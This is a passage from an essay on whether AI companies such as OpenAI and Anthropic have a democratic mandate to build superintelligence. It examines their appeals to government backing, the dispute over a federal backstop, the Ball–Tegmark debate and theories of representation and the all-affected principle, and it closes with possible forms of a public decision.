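Suchman defines legitimacy as a perception, the kind of definition Beetham objected to. This definition can explain how a company comes to be seen as legitimate without showing that it deserves to be. There is little evidence that official backing has persuaded American voters, who have become more worried about AI since the Stargate launch. Such backing may be more persuasive to investors and foreign governments.

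### Two meanings of "democratic AI"

AI companies often call their work "democratic", which can mean either that they build the AI in one or more democracies or that the public controls its development through votes or elected representatives. A company in San Francisco can meet the first definition without asking anyone's permission, because it only needs an office there.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mostly used the first meaning in a *Washington Post* op-ed in July 2024. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) reports that he called control of AI the "urgent question of our time". *The Future of AI* (Losey, 2024) quotes the choice he offered between a world in which "the United States and allied nations advance a global AI" and one in which authoritarian governments use AI to expand their power. He was contrasting countries and did not include companies'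 power over the public in that choice.

Altman's requests to Washington fit this reading. In *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*, Altman (2024) asked for security measures to protect the coalition's lead, partnerships to provide American firms with computing power, and a clearer commercial diplomacy for AI. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* detected an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself. *Sam Altman’s Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power*, by the campaign group Center for AI Policy, was harsher and dismissed his agenda as a request for public money without any concrete safety proposals. That is a little unfair, since Altman also raised the idea of an international agency for AI, though he gave hardly any details.

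In March 2025 OpenAI responded to the White House's request for comments on what became the AI Action Plan. It described a contest between American-led AI built on democratic principles and the Chinese Communist Party's authoritarian AI. It also asked for relief from state AI laws and warned that "layers of laws and bureaucracy" could keep people from enjoying the benefits of AGI. Elected legislators write those state laws, so OpenAI was invoking democratic principles while asking the federal government to weaken one of the main ways the public could control AI.

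According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI for Countries Offers 'A Clear Alternative to Authoritarian Versions of AI'*, OpenAI's principles of democratic AI were that people should be free to choose how they use and direct it, that governments should not use it to centralize control, and that companies should compete in a free market. These principles would protect users and competitors, but none of them gives voters a say in what OpenAI builds. The announcement of OpenAI for Countries also mentioned "global democratic input to shape AI", which is closer to giving the public a say, as something to explore in the future.

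The first country to join the program was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* nevertheless described the program as "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships". "Democratic" here seems to mean that the country is working with the United States rather than China. That could be a good reason for the deal, since the Emirates might otherwise buy Chinese technology, but it concerns alliances rather than democracy.

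OpenAI also had a commercial reason for the program. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted that OpenAI needed to expand abroad for its huge investments to pay off, and that participating countries would help fund the infrastructure. In its security policy for the program, OpenAI promised that nobody would gain access to its models and internal systems without its "direct approval". This is sensible protection against theft, but it also means that a country's taxpayers could help pay for a data center while their government would still need OpenAI's permission to examine the models inside.

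### Companies that say they should not decide alone

OpenAI used the second sense before it used the first. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two colleagues wrote that people around the world "should democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems", but admitted that they didn't know how to design a mechanism for this. OpenAI then gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of collecting the public's views on how AI models should behave.

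In the same essay, however, they argued that stopping superintelligence would be risky and extremely difficult because it was "inherently part of the technological path we are on". On this view, people could decide on its limits but not on whether to have it. This is what Suchman means by taking something for granted. By the standard used here, it leaves the public without a real alternative.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that "key decisions about AI" should be made through democratic processes, "and not just made by AI labs". Whether to build superintelligence is surely a key decision. If Altman thought government support had already settled it, he could easily have said so there.

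Anthropic's Dario Amodei also uses the first sense when he writes about a coalition of democracies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he proposed that democracies share chips with each other, deny them to adversaries, and gradually attract other countries. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression, whereas the label on Stargate UAE only describes the program.

Amodei also argued for public control over companies. He worried that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and called for a law that would require independent tests of powerful models and let the government block their release. In January he had called AI companies the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He compared his proposal to aviation regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe airplane,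 but it doesn't decide whether the country wants airplanes. Similarly, Amodei's law would let officials block a particular model, for reasons such as its usefulness for making biological weapons, but not decide whether anyone should build superintelligence. He does think much stricter rules may soon be needed.

The other large developers invoke government in different ways. In February 2025, Google's AI chief Demis Hassabis and a colleague wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" while announcing new company principles that dropped an earlier promise not to build AI for weapons. In November 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to American defense agencies and similarly argued that American open models were good for the democratic world. In July 2025, xAI advertised its new Pentagon contract when it launched Grok for Government, a set of products for government customers.

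Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has more recently presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against control by a few companies and governments. This is a third idea, because it relies on access instead of voting. Someone who can use Meta's superintelligence would have more power than someone who can't, but Meta would still have decided by itself to build it.

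By the summer of 2026, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had all called for regulation in writing (Axios, *Behind the Curtain: AI godfathers converge on regulations*, 2026), and more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies had petitioned Washington for tools to slow development. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes.

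AI companies can hardly claim that the White House authorized the race when Trump's adviser David Sacks denied that they needed permission. Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that Sacks replied to Amodei that September, telling him to go ahead, since Anthropic was the frontier, and to stop pretending that the companies needed anyone else's permission.

These statements are some of the best evidence against the charge that companies hide behind the government. But companies risk little by making them while Congress isn't acting, so it also matters what they do when legislators try to act. When OpenAI published policy ideas in April 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that some of them were good, including auditing and incident reporting. But he also pointed to OpenAI president Greg Brockman's support for the super PAC Leading the Future.

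### The argument over a backstop

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the company hoped banks, private equity firms and perhaps the government would help finance its chips. She mentioned a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would make loans cheaper because taxpayers would cover some of the losses if OpenAI couldn't pay.

Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. The next day Sacks posted, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He reasoned that the country had at least five major frontier companies, so if one failed, others could replace it. Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters".

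The denial was narrower than it sounded. A week before Friar spoke, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and servers, and to offer manufacturers grants, loans or loan guarantees. Altman acknowledged discussing guarantees for chip factories in the United States. He said these differed from help for OpenAI because a domestic chip industry would benefit the whole country. The distinction is fair, though OpenAI would be one of the factories' biggest customers.

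A guarantee would have made Stargate partly a public project, because the public would have shared the risk. Congress would probably have had to fund it, and members could have asked for something in return. Sacks's reply suggests that the administration wanted an American company to win but didn't much mind which one. OpenAI could cite the president's enthusiasm for its data centers, but responsibility for their debts remained private.

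### Handing decisions to AI

A year later, AI executives were arguing about who should be in charge once superintelligence exists. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. In February, Amodei had told an interviewer that people would want to leave decisions to AI where lives and safety are at stake, though he also said they would want to stay in charge in many cases.

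Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman had said earlier that month, "I want people to have the agency over the future," and neither man named Anthropic.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) explains that Amodei opposed letting AI govern but had mixed views on letting it finish tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’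 free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

He also accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans.

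The executives disagreed less than they seemed to. Altman and Amodei both called handing over government or society to AI a "terrible idea". They also had a business reason to say so, since some AI leaders privately feared that talk of a handover was feeding the public backlash, though that doesn't make them insincere. But while they argued about how people should live with superintelligence, they all represented companies that were still developing more powerful AI.

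On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but proposed limits on how far superintelligence could exceed people. AI companies would agree on these limits together, and could pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future.

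That sentence allows for never building superintelligence, which OpenAI's leaders had treated as nearly impossible in 2023. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not propose where to set the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but did not explain how society would decide. By the standard used here, the proposal lacks a competent decision-maker, and Altman and Brockman can't supply one by themselves because companies can't pass laws.

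*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported on December 1 that Amodei had again urged the federal government to pass a law regulating every frontier AI company, and that his proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. His rivals may suspect that rules he designed would suit his own company. If Congress passed them anyway, they would at least have been approved by a legislature that could have rejected them.

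### Is the charge of borrowing fair?

Critics of the industry have long warned of what Fortune (2026) calls "industrial capture", in which a handful of companies control powerful AI while working closely with governments. The companies can fairly complain that critics would call them unaccountable if they ignored the government, but accuse them of borrowing its authority when they work with it. Most people who worry about private power want companies to answer to elected officials, which requires talking to them.

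Cooperation with government can give the public more power over a company or only make the company look better. Amodei's testing law would give the public more power, because officials could block a model. Trump's praise at the Stargate launch only made the companies look better, because it gave nobody new power to refuse anything. Most cooperation is somewhere in between. When OpenAI shares a model with government testers before release, for instance, officials learn about its dangers even if they can't stop the release.

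The companies are also right that an elected government is very different from an autocracy. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon and win in one of two courts, residents of Wilmington, Ohio, could overturn their council's data center zoning, and Senator Sanders could propose banning superintelligence. The Chinese Communist Party allows no comparable challenge to its rule. If someone is going to build superintelligence, it is better done where voters can still object. AI that is democratic in the first sense can become democratic in the second, but only if voters or their representatives make the decision.

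These companies suggest that they have public approval by associating themselves with government. In the statements quoted here, none of them says outright that the public has approved superintelligence, so it would be unfair to accuse them of lying about a mandate. Readers are left to infer one, and the companies never have to defend that inference.

### What a company could honestly say

| Official act | What a company can infer | What it can't infer |
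|---|---|---|
| A defense contract | Officials want to use this product on these terms | The public approves of its next model |
| A summit statement signed by 35 countries | Those governments accept the text they signed | Their voters have accepted the risks of superintelligence |
| A national AI strategy | The current government wants the industry to grow | The legislature has approved the strategy, or it covers superintelligence |
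| A president's praise at a launch | The president likes the project, or wants people to think so | Someone with the power to refuse has reviewed and approved it |

The inferences in the middle column still have some value. A company with a defense contract has satisfied a demanding customer, and a company whose industry is part of a national strategy can reasonably expect officials to help with permits.

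AI companies speak more carefully to investors than to the public. As Basu reported, Anthropic's stock offering prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about serious risks, but no similar law covers a company that lets the public think it has a mandate. A developer that wanted to be as careful with citizens as with shareholders could tell the public that the government supports its industry, that no legislature has decided whether anyone should build superintelligence, and that the developer is going ahead on its own judgment.

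## Does AI development need a democratic mandate at all?

A company may not need anyone else's approval to build superintelligence. The makers of the printing press and the mobile phone did nothing wrong by building them without a public vote. A defender of the AI race can therefore accept that no legislature has authorized superintelligence but deny that this is a problem. Defenders usually appeal to freedom, the judgment of elected representatives, competition with China and the benefits that AI could bring.

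### Freedom to build

In a free society, people may generally do whatever the law doesn't forbid. Dean Ball, the lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, applied this principle to superintelligence in a 2025 debate with Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. In the transcript, Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball says companies should be free to develop and release new technology unless they act recklessly or with gross negligence. People who suffer harm can sue.

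Ball told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that superintelligence was 80 to 90 percent likely within 20 years, but he doubts that the public could make a decision about it. "History does not unfold by show of hands," he wrote in an essay that the Alexander Hamilton Institute quotes. He is right that humanity doesn't decide as a single agent, but governments do make decisions about particular technologies. Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner, for instance, and dozens of countries have banned human cloning.

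The usual limit on freedom is harm to others. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) quotes John Stuart Mill's view that preventing such harm is the only good reason to use power over people against their will, and notes that disliking what the neighbors do shouldn't count as harm. A majority that just found AI distasteful would therefore not be justified in stopping it. Putting bystanders' lives at risk is different, which is why pilots need licenses.

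Tegmark challenged Ball on this by asking whom a company would pay if everyone were extinct. Ball conceded that lawsuits wouldn't help then, or in any disaster that cost more than the company was worth. If someone used an OpenAI model to start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, the victims could bankrupt OpenAI and still recover very little. Ball agreed that such risks are a classic reason for preventive public policy, though he had seen no persuasive account of how AI would cause extinction.

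Tegmark wanted developers to show independent experts that a system was safe enough before releasing it, as drugmakers do. He cited the drug thalidomide but greatly overstated its harm in the United States, saying it had caused over 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The true history supports his argument better. Most of the victims, perhaps 10,000 in all, were in other countries, because Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve the drug without better evidence of its safety.

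Ball replied that AI is too general for this kind of regulation. Aviation officials check that turbine blades meet a standard and don't ask anyone to prove that a plane will never crash. An AI regulator would need either very broad powers or very narrow ones, and he expected broad ones. Industries that felt threatened could then use the regulator to block useful changes, perhaps by demanding that no model put anyone out of work.

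He may be right about that, and it is a good reason for Congress to write the rules carefully. But it doesn't give a company the right to decide how much danger everyone else should live with. The liberty argument does succeed against the more extreme demand that the public approve every new model. A general law let an official refuse thalidomide without Congress voting on the drug itself, but no comparable law covers superintelligence.

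### Representatives who use their judgment

In November 1774 the voters of Bristol elected two members of Parliament. One of them said that his will ought to be subservient to theirs. The other, Edmund Burke, disagreed. In his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, he told them that a representative should give their wishes great weight but also owed them his judgment, and that he "betrays, instead of serving you" if he gives up that judgment for their opinion.

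Political theorists call this the trustee view of representation. Members of Congress could use it to defend permitting superintelligence despite the polls, as British MPs could use it to defend their vote on the death penalty.

But Congress hasn't made such a decision. Burke valued representatives' judgment because they met, heard the arguments and reached a conclusion together. He criticized reasoning in which "the determination precedes the discussion" and one group deliberates while another decides. That fairly describes American AI policy, since Trump made dominance the goal before he asked for comments.

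Burke described Parliament as a deliberative assembly, and a few members' remarks to reporters are not a conclusion reached by an assembly. This is a problem for the argument a defender could make that members have made a judgment by leaving the companies alone.

A minority of legislators could in principle force a recorded vote on the issue. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, points out that legislatures sometimes let less than a majority demand one, so that voters can hold each member responsible. The US Constitution gives this power to one-fifth of the members present in either chamber. However, they can use it only on a question already before the chamber, and party leaders mostly control what gets there. House members can bring up a bill against their leaders' wishes, but they need signatures from a majority.

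Trustees also have to face the voters afterwards. According to the introduction to one edition of his speech, Burke went against Bristol's wishes on several issues, lost its support and withdrew from the 1780 election. He didn't suffer much for it, because a patron gave him a safe seat that he kept until he retired.

### If China will build it anyway

The race argument holds that a rival will build superintelligence whatever Americans decide, so waiting for public consent would only give the rival the lead. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* calls a proposed ban futile and potentially dangerous. On the other side, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a treaty that might postpone superintelligence for decades, but acknowledges that the treaty would mean giving up America's technological lead,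 forgoing some useful AI and imposing costs on industry and financial markets.

These are drawbacks of stopping development, but Congress could debate superintelligence and vote on it while the companies kept working. That would slow the companies only if Congress voted no.

Urgency can excuse a leader who acts before asking for approval. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends troops into combat has to notify Congress within 48 hours and, unless Congress approves, must generally withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 if they need the time to leave safely. Presidents have often disputed or stretched these limits, but it is sensible to give a president some time in an emergency and then require Congress to decide. Congress can also act quickly, as it did when it declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Trump made AI dominance federal policy in January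 2025. If this was a response to an emergency, that emergency had lasted more than 22 months by December 2026.

Someone who thinks the government should *never* ask the public about AI development needs a stronger argument than the need for speed. Secrecy might provide one, as it did for the atomic bomb, but AI companies publicly announce their models and ambitions. The remaining reason is fear that the public would say no. Someone who believes a refusal would be a disaster can hold that view sincerely, but they are then arguing that the public shouldn't have this choice, however much time there is to ask.

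The race premise also needs evidence. Its defenders have to show that China is trying to build superintelligence, that it could succeed fairly soon even if American companies slowed down, and that it would reject or cheat on an agreement to stop. Showing that China wants better AI or a larger market share isn't enough. They also have to show that the winner could control what it had built. Without control, coming first would be worth very little and might only bring the disaster forward.

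The public evidence on China's intentions is thin. Trump says that President Xi Jinping is "all in". According to Common Dreams, Xi proposed an international framework for AI in 2026 that included "meaningful human control". *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris as saying that Xi personally asked for an agreement with President Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. These statements are weak evidence, because a government can talk about cooperation while it races. American intelligence agencies may know more, and they could brief Congress in a closed session before members voted in public.

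### Who bears the loss

Superintelligence might cure diseases and make nearly everyone richer. If it did, few people would complain afterwards that nobody had asked them. Scharpf calls legitimacy that comes from good results "output legitimacy", or government for the people. This argument is hard to dismiss when the possible benefits are so large.

Some rough arithmetic shows what the argument has to assume. According to the treaty proposal, many people put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 800 million lives. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, and that a delay would remove the danger completely. The delay would then save more lives than it lost unless it lasted longer than about 13 years (800 ÷ 60).

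So a defender who is very optimistic about the benefits has a real case against waiting for decades. But this calculation counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born, and counting them could justify a much longer delay. Arithmetic can't settle whether to count them, or whether anyone may gamble with other people's lives at favorable odds.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) is about which values AI systems should follow, but its argument is also helpful here. It separates reasons for democracy that depend on better results from reasons that don't. Certainty about which values are right could justify imposing them. Because nobody has that certainty, the idea is to give everyone affected a say, so that a political justification makes up for the missing theoretical one. The same reasoning applies to a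 gamble when people disagree about which risks are worth taking.

Good results also come too late to justify the decision. A lawyer who bets a client's savings on a horse has done wrong even if the horse wins, and the client bears the loss if it doesn't. Shareholders in AI companies would receive a large part of the gains from superintelligence, but everyone would share the worst losses, including people who never bought a share or used a chatbot. In *The perpetual technological cage*, one person who signed a petition against superintelligence gave as the reason that without a global consensus, everyone will share the risks but not the benefits.

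### People who can't vote in America

Even if every American voted yes after a well-informed debate, the 96 percent of the world's people who live elsewhere would have had no say.

The philosopher Robert Goodin's 2007 paper *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* explains why this is a problem for democracy and not only for foreigners. Before a group can vote on anything, someone has to decide who belongs to it. The group can't decide this by voting, because it would first need to know who could take part in that vote. Most countries decide who belongs by territory and nationality. Goodin thought these criteria made sense mainly because people who live close together tend to affect each other, so the real basis for a right to vote is having interests at stake. For example, a national limit on fishing binds only that country's boats, but it affects everyone who fishes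 the same waters.

The all-affected principle holds that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. Goodin noticed that a vote can't be limited to the people actually affected, because nobody knows who they are until the decision has been made. For example, a river town might be choosing whether to build a bridge upstream, which would affect only farmers, or downstream, which would affect only fishermen. Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. He accepted that this would give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world", as Lagerspetz quotes him.

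Lagerspetz objects that people adopted the principle because they hoped it would show where to draw the boundaries between democracies, but Goodin's version ideally has no boundaries. He adds that it would let huge numbers of people vote on matters that hardly concern them. Goodin replies that people with no interest in a question will vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz finds this unrealistic because people often vote from prejudice or a wish to interfere, and a million such voters could overrule a thousand people whose lives were at stake.

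In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, Arrhenius partly defends the all-affected principle by arguing that a principle can be a sound ideal and still be a bad procedure, just as someone can believe in maximizing happiness without trying to calculate it before every action. Lagerspetz replies that we can at least measure how close we have come to maximizing happiness, whereas nobody can say whether a vote of one nation is closer to the all-affected ideal than a vote of one city.

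This dispute matters little for superintelligence, because the case for including foreigners doesn't need Goodin's extreme version of the principle. A modest version, covering people whose interests a decision is likely to affect significantly, includes anyone a superintelligence might kill or put out of work. Lagerspetz himself thinks a much weaker form of the principle may be defensible.

A harder objection to giving everyone affected a vote is that the same principle would have let Soviet citizens vote on the American hydrogen bomb, which hardly any American would have accepted in 1950. It would now give a vote to 1.4 billion people in China, whose government doesn't let them choose their own leaders freely. A global referendum on superintelligence is therefore not a serious possibility.

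Goodin has suggested more practical substitutes. The notes on his 2007 paper describe a system of international law under which countries would compensate outsiders for harm, but Tegmark's question about whom to pay after an extinction applies here too. In a later chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), he proposes that foreigners might vote only on the kinds of law that strongly affect them, much as federal systems divide authority. The closest option available today is a treaty, in which other governments could speak for their people, though some of those governments would not be democratic.

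### A petition that asks for public consent

The *Statement on Superintelligence* makes public approval a condition for developing superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition that governments would lift only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and only if there is also "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute released the statement on October 22, 2025, and its signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025).

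Critics think these conditions are impossible to meet. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence* argues that they amount to a permanent ban. A reader of Mowshowitz's blog asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever satisfied them. Probably very few have, but cellphone makers didn't warn that their product might cause human extinction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, told the Future of Life Institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That slightly understates the text, which does call for a prohibition.

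Ball's objection is more practical. He told other commentators that he would have stayed silent if the Statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. He worried about making permission depend on proof of safety, because he didn't see how researchers could study whether superintelligence was safe without building a good deal of it. In the debate with Tegmark, he added that a ban with an exception for approved researchers would create a monopoly, perhaps a global one, that could also be dangerous. Tegmark answered that people rightly demanded an end to child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Mowshowitz, who also signed, doubted that the only choices were a world organization with unchecked power and building superintelligence as soon as possible.

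The signers left "public buy-in" undefined, which matters more here. They didn't specify whether they meant Americans or everyone, how large a majority would count as strong, or whether a poll would be enough. Companies could try to manufacture buy-in. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, remembers hearing there that the company needed to sell the public on AGI, or people would be angry and not let OpenAI build it. If a good advertising campaign could satisfy the condition, the condition would have the defect that Beetham saw in treating legitimacy as a matter of belief.

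### What a real decision could look like

| Form | Who would decide | A question they could answer |
|---|---|---|
| A statute naming the aim | Congress and the president | May companies build AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field? |
| A conditional vote | Congress, in two stages | May companies continue up to a stated level of ability, then wait for a second vote? |
| A referendum | Voters | Should the law permit superintelligence, yes or no? |
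| A citizens' assembly | A group of ordinary people chosen by lot, advising Congress | Under what conditions, if any, should anyone build it? |

A statute would be the most direct form of mandate, but it would have to define superintelligence. Ball feared that a legal definition would ban a hypothetical system that solved the great problems of mathematics, sped up science and surpassed every human programmer without endangering anyone. The broad definition in the Sanders–Casar bill shows that his fear is reasonable. Tegmark would avoid the problem by having the law define unacceptable harms instead. That might make a better safety law, but Congress could pass it without saying whether it wanted superintelligence.

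The size of the majority would also matter. Goodin thinks supermajorities can be appropriate for big decisions, such as amending a constitution. A two-thirds requirement in the Senate would let 34 senators prevent superintelligence if the vote were on permitting it, or keep the companies going if the vote were on banning it.

A conditional vote would let Congress put off the hardest decision until it knew more, as the Bundestag did when it reserved the right to decide whether the Kalkar reactor could start. The weakness, which follows from Ball's point about research, is that the second vote may come after the danger has begun if companies have to build most of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe.

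The result of a referendum can depend on who is allowed to vote. Arrhenius gives the example of Stockholm, where only the city's residents voted on a charge for driving into the center, although many people in the suburbs drove in regularly. Suburbs that held their own votes mostly opposed it. A national referendum on superintelligence would exclude far more of the people affected, because it would leave out everyone in other countries. The Constitution provides no procedure for a national referendum, so without an amendment the vote could only be advisory.

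Members of a citizens' assembly would have time to study the subject, which most voters don't. But everyone else would have to accept the conclusions of strangers they hadn't chosen and couldn't remove. The philosopher Cristina Lafont calls this blind deference. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) replies that the deference needn't be blind if the public can follow the proceedings and argue with members online. This would help, but the public still couldn't overrule the assembly.

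Another proposal would give the public authority over how AI behaves. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* describes a "public constitutional AI", in which a model must follow rules that the public adopts through open procedures and can later amend. Thresholds would limit this requirement to the most important cases. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* presents public constitutional AI as one of several possible paths. Such rules would be a large improvement on those a company writes for itself, but the public could write them for a superintelligence without ever being asked whether it wanted a superintelligence.

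Some of these forms work better together. Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens and a chairperson to consider its constitutional ban on abortion. The assembly heard from experts and recommended a change, a parliamentary committee examined its work, and in May 2018 about 66 percent of voters approved removing the ban. This process let a group of citizens study the question closely while leaving voters free to reject their answer. Congress could similarly commission an assembly and then hold a recorded vote on its recommendations. The Irish process took about a year and a half from the assembly's first meeting on abortion to the referendum, less time than has passed since Trump made AI dominance federal policy.
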